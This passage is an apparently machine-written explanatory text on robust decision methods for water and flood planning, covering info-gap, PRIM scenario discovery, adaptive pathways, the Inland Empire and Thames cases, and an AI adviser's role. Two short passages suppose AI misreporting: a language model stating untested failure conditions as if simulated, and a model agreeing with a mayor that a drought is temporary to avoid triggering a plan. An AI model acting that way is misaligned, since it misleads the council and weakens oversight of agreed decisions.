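A city with several goals can set a threshold for each and count the futures in which an option meets them all. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) recommends a measure of this kind after a study of water planning in North Carolina's Research Triangle, provided that analysts carefully elicit the thresholds from the people concerned. In the water example, suppose the council wants at least 20 million dollars and at least 70% of the river's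 summer flow. With the flows assumed earlier, the reservoir leaves only 60% and fails, while leak repair and desalination leave 90% and pass in every future. This measure suits a council that can't agree on a trade-off between dollars and river flow, because it doesn't require one.

### Info-gap: how wrong the estimate can be

Info-gap decision theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and a required result:

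robustness = greatest distance from the best estimate within which the option always meets the requirement

To apply it to the water example, we treat the middle future as the best estimate, place the wet and dry futures at a distance of 1 on either side, and assume payoffs change linearly between them. The intake's payoff is 60 million in the middle future and falls by 100 million between there and the dry future. If the city needs at least 30 million, the intake fails once the climate moves more than 0.30 of the way from the middle future to the dry one.

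| Option | Robustness if the city needs 30 million | If it needs 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| A: river intake | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B: reservoir | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| C: leak repair | never fails in the range | fails at the estimate |
| D: desalination | 0.67 | 0 |

This gives more detail than counting three futures. At 50 million, the intake, the reservoir and desalination tied with two passes each, but here the reservoir clearly has the most room for error. A council can also easily understand that the reservoir earns at least 50 million unless the climate moves more than a third of the way from the middle future toward the dry one.

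Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, objects that info-gap searches only around an admittedly doubtful estimate. Under severe uncertainty, the true values may lie far outside the region searched. The water example supports his objection. If the adviser's best estimate had been the dry future, desalination would have a robustness of 1 at a requirement of 50 million, and the other three options would fail at once. Sniedovich also shows that the method is mathematically a form of Wald's maximin, applied to the neighbourhood of the estimate. McPhail and colleagues agree that the search is local and exclude info-gap from their comparison as unsuited to deep uncertainty. They add that it assumes all uncertain factors deviate from their estimates at the same rate.

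Ben-Haim answers that info-gap is not a worst-case analysis. Uncertainty often has no known limit, so there may be no worst case, but a planner can still ask how large an error a plan could tolerate and still deliver an acceptable result. This is a fair reply to the charge that info-gap is maximin under another name, since the bounds maximin needs are often arbitrary. It does not answer the objection that info-gap measures robustness only around one estimate, because tolerating large errors around a badly wrong estimate gives little protection. Info-gap is most useful to an AI adviser as a check on a recommendation that already rests on a best estimate. The adviser can repeat the calculation from each informed party's estimate and see whether the same option always tolerates the largest error.

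### When the measures agree

McPhail and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters in three cases:

- 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply, in 125 futures
- 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy, in 28 futures
- 11 flood plans for the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine delta, in 3,000 futures

For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures put them in the same order. In the water example, maximin and minimax regret agree on four of the six pairs, or 67%. They differ on the reservoir and leak repair, and maximin has a tie between the reservoir and desalination where minimax regret does not. These are some of the results, as percentages of pairs:

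| Measures compared | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Waas flood damage | Waas casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret and the plain average | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Minimax regret and the worst case | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Worst case and best case | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |
| Minimax regret and steadiness | 63 | 97 | 6 | 87 | 89 |

Measures were more likely to agree when their formulas were similar, especially in how they combine the numbers in the last step. They were also more likely to agree when one plan consistently beat another across futures, since any sensible measure will rank a plan higher if it does better in every future. For flood damage on the Waas, even ranking plans by their best case or by their worst case gave the same order for 95% of pairs. The plans in the water example have no such consistency, so the winner changes easily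 with the measure.

The figure for Adelaide is low because many of the plans had a reliability of 0% in their worst future, so the worst-case measure ranked them as equal. A designer who sees many identical worst-case scores should take them as a sign that the measure no longer distinguishes the options.

The 6% for irrigation at Lake Como means that two measures of "robustness" rank the plans in almost opposite orders. The steadiness measure adds up how far a plan falls below its own median in its worse half of futures, so a predictable plan scores well however little it delivers. A scheme that paid 10 million dollars in every future would score as well as leak repair, which pays 40 million. Measures that penalise variation can even give an option a lower score when it improves. If the reservoir earned 200 million in a wet future instead of 70 million, its average payoff divided by its standard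 deviation would fall from 2.3 to 1.2, although it would do better in that future and no worse in the others.

In *How robust is a robust policy?*, Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016) avoid this by reporting the average and the spread separately. They compare five robustness measures on policies for making Europe's energy system more sustainable, and advise analysts to use more than one. In the water example, the reservoir averages 51.7 million dollars with a gap of 50 million between its best and worst payoffs, and leak repair averages 40 million with no gap. The council can then decide whether certainty is worth giving up 11.7 million on average, a trade-off that a combined score would hide.

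Two robustness measures can agree on the order of most pairs of plans and still rank different plans first. The 72 Adelaide plans form 2,556 pairs, so 95% agreement leaves about 128 pairs ranked differently, and the top two plans may be one of those pairs. The published agreement figures also exclude measures based on the share of futures in which a plan meets a threshold. Herman and colleagues included such measures and found that the definition of robustness and other choices of method led to substantially different water plans, although their two regret measures mostly agreed.

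*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate study, found much the same when it compared two regret measures. Minimax regret and average regret both favoured stringent cuts and gave similar results up to 2050, but they differed on when emissions should turn negative. This agreement is reassuring, but an adviser that uses average regret has assumed that all the futures are equally likely. Ranking options by average regret always gives the same order as ranking them by average payoff, because every option's payoffs are subtracted from the same set of best payoffs.

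### Picking a rule and reporting it

The rule should depend on what the person most needs to avoid. If the city must avoid a specific outcome, such as running out of water or defaulting on its debt, a threshold fits. If the worry is building an expensive plant that turns out to be unnecessary, or failing to build one that was needed, regret is the right measure, as long as every option on the list is a serious one. The worst case suits choices where one bad outcome would be ruinous and some options prevent it better than others. Info-gap is enough for a person who is reasonably confident in one forecast and wants to know its safety margin.

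The severity of failure also affects how many extreme futures to count. McPhail and colleagues contrast a city's water supply, where failure is severe enough to justify considering the extremes, with a stream restoration project on a fixed budget, where the average ecological result may matter more. One compromise is to score each option by the regret it exceeds in only 10% of futures, instead of by its largest regret. This prevents a single freak simulation from determining the score, but it also ignores the worst tenth of futures, which may be the reason the city asked for a robust plan.

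The person should settle the rule and any threshold before seeing which option wins. Otherwise it is too easy to look through the measures until one favours the plant that the mayor already wanted. An AI adviser can compute every measure in a moment, which makes it easier to search for a favourable one but also to show how much the result depends on the rule.

An adviser that recommends a robust option should therefore name the rule it used, state any threshold or weight, and say what it would have recommended under a different rule. In the water example, it could write, "I recommend the reservoir because its maximum regret in dollars, 50 million, is the lowest of the four options. If you need at least 30 million in every future, or care most about the worst payoff, leak repair is the better choice. Leak repair would also have the lowest maximum regret if the river intake were not available."

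## Finding the conditions under which an option fails

The council knows that the reservoir does worst in a dry future, but not how dry the climate would have to be for it to fail, or whether a dry climate would be enough on its own. It can find out through scenario discovery, the third step of the RDM loop, in which a program searches for simple conditions shared by the simulated futures where an option fails. David Groves and Robert Lempert published the approach in 2007, and Benjamin Bryant and Lempert refined it in 2010. They used the patient rule induction method (PRIM), a search procedure published in 1999 by the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher.

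### How the search works

Suppose the adviser simulates the reservoir in 1,000 futures, spread evenly over the four uncertain factors in the framing table: river flow, growth in demand, pumping by farmers and the price of electricity. The city needs at least 30 million dollars, and the reservoir earns less than that in 200 of the futures. PRIM looks for a "box", meaning a range for each factor, that contains mostly failures:

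1. Start with a box that holds all 1,000 futures.
2. Try cutting a thin slice, say 10% of the futures, from the top or bottom of each factor's range.
3. Make the cut that most increases the share of failures among the futures that remain.
4. Repeat with the smaller box until it holds too few futures to cut again.
5. Show a person the whole series of boxes, and let them choose one.

If the 100 futures with the highest river flow include no failures, cutting them leaves 200 failures among 900 futures, or 22%. The 100 futures with the cheapest electricity probably include about 20 failures, because the price of electricity hardly affects the reservoir, so cutting them leaves the share at about 20%. Irrelevant factors drop out because cutting on them barely changes the share of failures. The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut does little damage.

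Analysts compare the boxes on two measures:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

Here are some of the boxes that the search might pass through:

| Conditions | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| River flow falls | 800 | 198 | 99% | 25% |
| River flow falls by more than 12% | 560 | 186 | 93% | 33% |
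| Flow falls by more than 12% and demand grows by more than 1.5% a year | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Flow falls by more than 20% and demand grows by more than 1.7% a year | 90 | 88 | 44% | 98% |

Low coverage means missed failures, and low density means false alarms. The box with 83% density misses 50 failures and includes 30 futures in which the reservoir does well enough. A council that fears running out of water might accept more false alarms to miss fewer failures. A council might prefer a denser box if preparing for a failure is expensive.

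Software can make this choice without anyone noticing. TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for transport planners, selects the last and densest box by default. In the table, that box would miss more than half of the failures. A worked example in EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* has 882 futures, of which 89 are of interest. The first box that PRIM returns has a density of 100% but a coverage of 51%, and it sets limits on six factors.

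Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, adds a third measure, interpretability, which is whether there are few enough boxes and conditions for people to understand. Few people could keep six conditions in mind during a council meeting. Bryant and Lempert showed what is lost by limiting the number of conditions. Their chart, reproduced in Lempert (2016), plots coverage against density separately for boxes with one, two, three and any number of conditions.

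### From a box to advice

If the council chooses the box with two conditions and 83% density, the adviser could write: "I recommend the reservoir, which earned at least 30 million dollars in 800 of the 1,000 futures I tested. It fell short in 150 of the 180 futures where river flow dropped by more than 12% and demand grew by more than 1.5% a year, and in 50 of the other 820."

This also suggests how to improve the plan. The city can influence demand, though not the river. If water-saving rules kept demand growth below 1.5% a year, the city would stay out of the box in any climate. The adviser would then score the reservoir and the rules together as a new option, since the rules cost money and some failures lie outside the box.

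The density of 83% is the share of failures among the 180 simulated futures in which both conditions occur. It depends on which futures someone chose to simulate, so it is not the probability that the reservoir will fail under those conditions. The narrowest box in the table holds 90 of these futures, and 98% of them are failures. Among the other 90, which are milder, 69% are failures. If the milder group is really four times as likely as the harsher one, the chance of failure is about 0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 98%, or 75%. None of these figures measures how likely the two conditions are.

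The council can discuss that likelihood separately, and it may not need to agree on a number. Suppose the reservoir earns an average of 20 million dollars inside the box and 65 million outside it, while leak repair always earns 40 million. If p is the probability of both conditions, leak repair has the higher expected value when:

20p + 65(1 − p) < 40, so p > 5/9, or about 56%

Farmers who put p at 10% and climate scientists who put it at 40% can therefore both support the reservoir. The two averages depend on how the adviser weights the futures, so the adviser should check that the threshold stays well above 40% under other weightings.

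### The Inland Empire water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. In 2005 it got slightly more than half of its water from local groundwater, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. Its long-range plan was to use 75% more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water by 2025. The plan did not account for climate change, and the agency worked with RAND to find out how much that omission mattered.

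RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how climate scientists combined projections from 21 global models and turned them into hundreds of possible sequences of monthly weather. The combined projections suggested that winter precipitation could rise by roughly 10% but would more likely fall, by up to 20%. To build the futures, the RAND team varied the weather along with other factors, such as delays to the recycling programme, the cost of imports and how much rain soaks into the ground.

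The main test used 200 futures, all with declining precipitation. A plan failed in a future if supplying water and covering shortages cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, 20% more than the agency expected. The 2005 plan failed in nearly 120 of the futures.

According to Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, the analysis considered six uncertain factors and found that high costs depended on three conditions occurring together:

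- precipitation falls by at least 10%
- the amount of rain that soaks into the aquifers falls by at least 3%
- climate change reduces imports by more than expected

If only one or two of these happened, the plan should do fairly well. This makes sense for an agency with several sources of water, because one can make up for another.

RAND then compared the original plan with eight alternatives. Some added new measures immediately and never changed again. Others included a regular check on the margin between supply and demand, with more water saving and storm-water capture if the margin became too small. These are four of the nine results:

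| Plan | High-cost futures out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, never updated | nearly 120 |
| 2005 plan with updates | about 30 |
| More recycling and dry-year storage now, with updates | 25 |
| All the extra measures now, no updates | almost none |

The agency chose the plan that failed in 25 futures. Doing everything at once would have been safer in the model, but RAND thought it might take too much staff time and political capital. Nobody had good figures for that burden, so the analysts ranked the plans by how hard they seemed to carry out. Accepting the failures to avoid an unmeasured burden may well have been sensible, but that choice is harder to check than the rest of the analysis.

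Lempert and colleagues report that the work helped build support for the plan, even among residents who doubted climate change. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency evidently found this kind of analysis useful, since its later resources plan, the *2015 IRP* (2015), has a RAND memo on climate resilience as an appendix. An independent newspaper account, the Los Angeles Times' *A utility that fills its own aquifers*, places the agency at the forefront of a shift toward local water. But the 2005 plan already called for this, so the shift is weak evidence that scenario discovery changed what the agency built. The agency's choice was also easier than most cities' will be, because it expected many local sources to become cheaper than imports and so could reduce its climate risk and save money at the same time.

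The team had left out every future in which precipitation stayed the same or rose, and the original plan did well in those. Its 120 failures out of 200 therefore don't mean that it had a 60% chance of failing.

### A dispute about terrorism insurance

RAND also used the method in a dispute where experts had already given an answer. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to compensate them for very large losses if they resumed this coverage. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money.

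RAND's analysts ran a model through thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. Two of these most affected whether the law saved taxpayers money: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. The two government agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, the law saved taxpayers money. The analysis thus gave members of Congress a question they could judge for themselves, which was whether they would really refuse to help after a major attack. Congress renewed the law, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

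### Where boxes go wrong

A box often fits the failures poorly because its sides must be parallel to the axes. Suppose a plan faces two stresses, each scored from 0 to 1, and fails whenever they add up to more than 1. On a chart of the two stresses, the failures fill a triangle that covers half of the square. The largest box containing only failures is the one where both stresses exceed 0.5. It covers a quarter of the square, so it contains only half of the failures. The only box that contains them all is the whole square, where the density of failures is 50%.

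To help with slanted regions, EMA Workbench can replace the original factors with weighted combinations of them before the search. The resulting conditions apply to those combinations, and one on "0.6 times river flow minus 0.8 times demand" is hard for a council to use. Adding a combination that already means something, such as the gap between demand and supply, is often better. At useR! 2009, a conference on the statistical language R, Bryant listed as an open problem how to find shapes other than boxes that people could still interpret.

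Failures can also occur in separate regions. The reservoir might fail in a long drought and also in a very wet future, if floods fill it with silt. A single box around both regions would include the good futures between them. PRIM can instead find one box, remove the futures inside it, and search again. Another procedure, attributed in EMA Workbench to Guivarch and colleagues (2016), keeps those futures but stops counting them as failures. This lowers the density of any second box that overlaps the first, so the search favors failures outside the first box. In the water example, the second search would target the 50 failures outside the chosen box.

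Several boxes may fit about equally well. If heavy pumping by farmers drains the river much as a dry climate does, a box defined by pumping and demand could have nearly the same coverage and density as one defined by flow and demand. Lempert (2020) explains that the software reports many alternative boxes so that people can choose the best one for their decision. An adviser that shows only one box could lead the council to monitor the river and ignore the farmers' pumping. Repeating the search on random subsets of the futures helps, because a factor that appears in nearly every result is more trustworthy than one that appears in only some.

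### Failure conditions from an AI adviser

A language model can list risks without running a simulation. Asked what could go wrong with the reservoir, it might mention drought, population growth, construction delays, rising costs and local opposition. Each is plausible, but a reader can't tell from the list how severe a drought would have to be, or whether it would matter without population growth. A list of risks for the Inland Empire plan could easily have included all six uncertain factors, but the agency would not have learned from it that three of them mattered, and only in combination.

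Such a list is still useful before the simulations, as a source of factors to vary. But the language model may present it as if it were a result. It can write "The reservoir fails if flow drops by more than 12%" even when nobody has run a simulation. A designer can prevent this by having ordinary code run the search and supply the numbers, and using the language model only to explain them. The adviser should also define failure, report the counts inside and outside the box, and separately list any risks it did not test. For example, the simulations can't show whether local opposition matters if the water model has no equation for it.

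The adviser can check its statement by simulating 1,000 new futures. PRIM selected the box because it fitted the first 1,000 well, so some of the fit may be luck, as in the optimizer's curse. If the density falls from 83% to about 80% in the new futures, the conditions are probably sound. If it falls to 50%, the adviser should withdraw them and search again with more futures.

Under a 2026 proposal, think tanks would test their AI policies in tens of thousands of simulated futures, use PRIM to find the conditions under which each policy fails, and prepare responses in advance. The proposal lists uncertain factors around a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, including whether the chip factories survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government will restrict exports of chip-making machines. The list does not show when a policy would fail. To find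 that out through scenario discovery, someone would first have to write a model connecting these factors to the policy's results.

That model would be much harder to check than a water model, which analysts can run on a past year. No past year had both a blockade of Taiwan and advanced AI, so a box found this way would mainly show what the modellers' assumptions imply. It could still be valuable if it exposed a combination of events nobody had planned for. But if many think tanks adapted the same model, they could all miss the same failure, as the proposal warns.

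## Building plans that change when signals appear

The council now knows that the reservoir is likely to fail if the river shrinks while demand grows quickly. It can build something modest now, watch the river and the water meters, and add another source if those conditions start to develop, rather than pay for full protection today. Planners call this an adaptive pathway. It consists of a first action, signals to watch, and later actions that the signals trigger.

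### From failure conditions to routes

The best-known method for designing such plans comes from Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. They describe ten steps, and these are the core of them:

1. Find the conditions under which each action stops meeting the goal, called its tipping point.
2. Estimate when those conditions might arrive in different futures. This is the action's "sell-by date", and a rough one will do, such as "in about 50 years, at the earliest 40 and at the latest 60".
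3. Chain the actions into routes, so that a new action starts before the previous one reaches its sell-by date.
4. Choose a first step that keeps the good routes open.
5. Decide which signals to watch, and set a trigger value for each at which the next action begins.

The result looks like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where planners can change to another line.

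Haasnoot and colleagues worked through an example for the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. They estimated that the current policy would be enough for about 30 years. These are some of the actions that could follow:

| Action | Enough until |
|---|---|
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 |
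| Raise the lake by 0.6 m | 2070–2090 |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m | after 2100 |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 |

Using water more efficiently is a better first step than raising the lake by 1.1 metres. Raising the lake would solve the problem for the rest of the century, but the country may never need to do it and can still do it later. People who want strong government control, people who put nature first and people who trust markets could all accept starting with efficient water use, though they prefer different routes afterwards. Meanwhile, planning rules would allow only adaptable buildings outside the dikes, so the country could still raise the lake.

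The dates depend heavily on the goal. According to later model results, the 30 years apply if the country accepts a water shortage once in a century. If it accepts one every ten years, the current policy lasts about 50 years. A council therefore can't set a trigger until it has quantified its goal. Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes avoid doing this. The researchers had no model fast enough to calculate the dates, so they relied on expert judgement and earlier studies. An AI adviser that has already simulated the city's water in 1,000 futures can get the dates from those simulations.

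### A reservoir with a desalination site in reserve

Suppose the city builds its reservoir in stages and buys a coastal site where it could add a desalination plant. This plan, option F, pays 65, 60 and 55 million dollars in the wet, middle and dry futures. In the wet and middle futures, that is 5 million less than the ordinary reservoir pays, because of the cost of the site and of building in stages. In the dry future, the city sees the drought coming, builds the plant and earns 35 million more than it would with the ordinary reservoir.

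At the original probabilities, F has an expected value of 0.5 × 65 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 55 = 61.5 million dollars, compared with 60 million for the river intake. Its largest regret is 35 million, in the wet future, compared with 50 million for the ordinary reservoir. If the middle future has a 30% chance, F has the highest expected value of the five options when the chance of a dry future is between 20% and 50%. The farmers and the climate scientists could therefore both support F without settling their argument.

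All of this assumes that the city notices the drought in time. If it misses the signal, F pays only 15 million in a dry future: the ordinary reservoir's 20 million minus the 5 million spent on flexibility. Suppose that happens 30% of the time. The average payoff in a dry future is then 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 15 = 43 million, and F's expected value drops to 59.1 million, just below the intake's. More generally:

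expected value of F = 61.5 − 8 × chance of missing the signal

F falls behind the intake when the city misses the signal more than about 19% of the time, and behind the ordinary reservoir when it misses more than 37.5%. If nobody monitors for the signal, the money spent on the coastal site is wasted, and F is worth $53.5 million and does worse than the ordinary reservoir in every future. Perfect monitoring is therefore worth $8 million to a city that has chosen F, and monitoring that misses 30% of droughts is worth $5.6 million.

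Missed signals matter more under minimax regret. If the adviser counts "dry, and nobody noticed" as a separate future, F's largest regret rises to 55 million, and the ordinary reservoir is again the better choice, at 50 million. This is true however rare a miss is, because the rule ignores probabilities. An adviser that recommends F for its low regret should say that the figure is valid only if the monitoring works.

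### Setting a trigger early enough

Most actions take years to carry out, so the city has to start well before the current one fails:

latest start date = date when the current action fails − years needed to build the next one

Suppose the first stage of the reservoir stops meeting the city's goal when the river carries 20% less water than today. Flow varies greatly from year to year, so the water company watches a ten-year average, which lags behind a steady decline. The table shows how far the average will have fallen by the latest start date. The figure in brackets is the chance that the average for a given decade would be at least that low if the climate had not changed, assuming yearly flows are independent with a standard deviation of 25% of today's average.

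| Time to build the plant | Flow falls by 1% of today's level a year | Flow falls by 2% of today's level a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 7.5% (17%) | 0.6% (47%) |
| 3 years | 12.5% (6%) | 5.6% (24%) |

If the plant takes eight years and the river declines quickly, the city has to start building when the river's average flow has barely changed. A trigger set that early would go off by chance almost half the time. Reserving a coastal site only partly solves this problem. Finishing the design and permits in advance as well could cut the eight years to three, which would let the city wait for much clearer evidence.

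Choosing a better signal also helps. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that population, land use and sea level change gradually, so planners can detect those changes more easily than changes in floods and droughts. In the water example, the search for failure conditions identified growth in demand as well as river flow, and the city can measure demand with its own meters.

Even with good signals, the city has to balance missed droughts against false alarms. Suppose building an unnecessary plant costs 30 million dollars, and a more sensitive trigger would cut missed droughts from 30% to 10% but also go off 10% of the time in the wet and middle futures. If the chance of a dry future is 20%, the change isn't worthwhile, because catching more droughts gains 0.2 × 0.2 × 40 = 1.6 million and the false alarms cost 0.8 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.4 million. If the chance is 50%, the gain is 4 million and the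 cost is 1.5 million. So farmers and climate scientists who both support F may still disagree about its trigger, but that disagreement is smaller than the one about which plant to build, and they can revisit it as evidence comes in.

### London's flood defences

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is one of the largest real tests of this approach. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, closes when a storm pushes the sea up the estuary. Upstream of it, walls and embankments hold back ordinary high tides. The plan, first published in 2012, sets out when to raise the walls and upgrade or replace the barrier. The heights for each stage are fixed but the dates can change, so if the sea rises faster than expected, London builds the same walls sooner.

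*Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency's monitoring review of the plan it manages, covers ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and attitudes to flood risk. The agency checks them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. Sea level at the mouth of the estuary gave a fairly clear signal, rising by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018 but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. River flows also seemed to be increasing, but they vary so much naturally that the agency couldn't tell whether the change would last.

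Barrier closures are another signal. The agency wants to keep them to an average of 50 a year, because staff can't maintain gates that are constantly in use. By early 2021 the barrier had closed nearly 200 times in almost 40 years, and about 50 of those closures came in the winter of 2013/14. A trigger based on one year's count would have gone off then, probably too early. But in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke calls that winter a wake-up call, since storm surges and heavy rain could easily combine in the same way again.

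The first full update came in 2023. This is how the main deadlines changed:

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide on the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The Environment Agency moved the decision on the barrier forward to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream upgrades from 5 years to between 10 and 15, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Errors in lead times, which tide gauges cannot detect, can therefore matter as much as errors in sea-level projections.

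The 2012 plan for the Thames Barrier favoured two options, but the update keeps all of them open because their costs and benefits now look much closer. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven, including an upgrade of the existing barrier and new barriers at two sites downstream. Until it chooses, the agency needs rights to land for every option, in an area where land is in very high demand. London is paying for flexibility, like the city that buys a coastal site it may never use.

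The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates are closing more often than expected. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If it takes 30 years, London would have to start by 2030 to finish by 2060, and should have started in 2020 to finish by 2050. A decision in 2040 could mean a new barrier in 2070, ten to twenty years late.

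The same report forecasts that closures will reach 50 a year by 2035, but the higher upstream walls, which would let the barrier stay open for more tides, aren't due until 2050. The agency could still gain time by raising some of those walls early or by upgrading the existing barrier. London is also better placed than it would be with a fixed plan, because it has already studied the alternatives and identified possible sites. But the case exposes a weakness in the method, since planners can monitor the right things and still act too late if construction takes nearly as long as the warning they get.

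### Regions that depend on one another

The Dutch Delta Programme covers flood protection and fresh water for the whole country. Its regions have separate pathways that affect one another, a problem the Thames plan largely avoids. For example, sending more of the Rhine's water toward the IJsselmeer would help fill the lake, but it would leave less for the western branches, where river water holds back salt from the sea. A switch in one region can therefore bring forward a tipping point in another, so somebody has to check the triggers together.

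Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017), in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, drew on their own work in the Dutch and British programmes. They found that pathways kept the planning moving until governments approved a long-term plan, and built political support for keeping options open. They saw three problems still to solve:

- detecting tipping points in time when nature varies so much
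- preparing for a switch to a radically different strategy
- keeping local authorities, businesses and other organisations committed once an adaptive plan replaces a fixed blueprint

Bloemen and colleagues are insiders and might judge the approach kindly, though they also used surveys and outside evaluations of the Dutch programme. Their evidence is mostly about how the plans were made, because it will take decades to see how well the plans work.

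Flexibility can weaken commitment because a town that expects the national plan to change has a reason to put off its own spending. Haasnoot and colleagues say an advantage of pathways is that they show how long a decision can wait if the politics are unfavourable, but a council can use the same information to excuse doing nothing. A flexible plan therefore needs to include something to do now and a date by which waiting has to end. The council can also agree in advance what happens if that date passes without a decision, for instance that the water company begins ordering the plant.

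Delay can also close off options unintentionally. If the city lets a developer build on the coastal site, it loses the option of a desalination plant, even if signals from the river later show that the plant is needed. Another department can cause this kind of lock-in, so the plan should list what the city must avoid doing as well as what it should build.

### What an AI adviser should leave behind

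Once the user closes an ordinary conversation with an AI adviser, nothing checks the river, so a recommendation to "monitor the situation" depends on somebody remembering it years later. An adviser that recommends F without arranging the monitoring may be recommending the version of F worth $53.5 million.

The minimum is a written plan that works even if nobody ever opens the adviser again. For the water example, and assuming that the permits are ready so the plant takes three years, it could look like this:

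| Item | What the adviser writes |
|---|---|
| First action | Build stage one of the reservoir. Buy the coastal site, and get the design and permits for the plant. |
| Signals | Ten-year average river flow, and yearly demand from the water meters. |
| Trigger values | Order the plant if average flow is 12% below today's, or if it is 5% below and demand is growing by more than 1.5% a year. |
| Who watches | The water company's chief engineer, who reports to the council every March. |
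| Latest date to switch | 2043 if flow falls by 1% of today's level a year, and 2033 if it falls by 2%. Recalculate every year. |

An adviser that runs on a schedule can also download the river readings, update the dates and send a warning. It can reconsider the advice when something outside the plan changes. If the price of electricity doubles, for example, desalination may no longer be the right backup, and a trigger based only on river flow would miss this. Checking now takes so little effort that there is little reason to wait five or ten years between reviews.

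Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a monthly test has a 1% chance of going off by accident, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is about 45%. The adviser can check every month but require the signal to persist before anyone spends money.

Over 20 years, the city may also change supplier or stop paying for the scheduled adviser, and the company behind it will replace the model many times. A new model may interpret "a serious drought" differently, which is a good reason to write the trigger as a number. The chief engineer should keep watching too, because a broken data feed can look the same as a river with no problems.

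When the trigger goes off, a mayor who doesn't want to pay for the plant might ask the adviser whether the drought is only temporary, and a model that goes along with a user's premises may argue that it is. The adviser should first report that the river has crossed the agreed value and state what the plan requires. If it thinks the trigger is wrong, it can separately propose a new one, with its reasons, for the council to approve.

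### Software that designs routes and triggers

Computers can help design these plans as well as monitor the signals. Even a few actions with several possible switching dates produce more routes than planners can compare by hand. *Designing Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways using Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Kwakkel and Haasnoot, 2017) therefore combines pathways with a method that searches for good compromises among several goals and tests them across many futures.

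Language models can draft the routes in words. Zeng and colleagues' AI agents wrote two pathways for the Dutch nitrogen crisis. The pathways differ in how well the country monitors nitrogen, which affects how far nature recovers, so the agents reached much the same lesson as option F. The system records the evidence and reasoning behind each step, so a council could trace why a route is on the map. It doesn't watch for signals or set trigger values.

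A program could also learn the trigger from simulations. For each of 1,000 futures, the adviser would record what the city could have observed by year ten and whether the reservoir failed by year 25. A machine learning model would then look for early patterns that predict failure, perhaps a mix of flow, demand and groundwater levels that planners would not have thought to combine. Testing the model on new simulated futures would show how often it misses droughts and how often it raises false alarms. The council needs both figures to decide whether F is worth its price.

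Those figures are reliable only if the simulated river varies as much as the real one. If it varies too little, every drought will look easy to predict, and the adviser might report a miss rate of 5% when the true rate is 30%. The city can check this by running the trigger on its own past records and counting how often it would have gone off.

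## Choosing which options to show

Now that the adviser has scored every option and described where each one fails, it has to decide which options to show the council. Listing those with the highest scores can produce a poor list. At the original probabilities, the river intake and the reservoir have the highest expected values of the four original options, and both do badly in a dry future. Desalination has the lowest expected value but would help most in that future.

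### Scoring the list as a whole

In 2009, Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier proposed a measure that scores the whole list at once, called setwise max regret. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, set out the full theory. The measure is the largest regret left when the person picks the best option on the list for the true case:

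setwise max regret = largest value, over all cases, of (best payoff of any available option − best payoff of any option on the list)

If the list is the intake and desalination, the city gets 100 million dollars in the wet future, 60 million in the middle one and 70 million in the dry one. The best available payoffs are 100, 65 and 70 million, so the largest regret is 5 million. Here are all six pairs:

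| Pair | Regret in wet future | Regret in middle future | Regret in dry future | Setwise max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D: intake, desalination | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B and D: reservoir, desalination | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| A and C: intake, leak repair | 0 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
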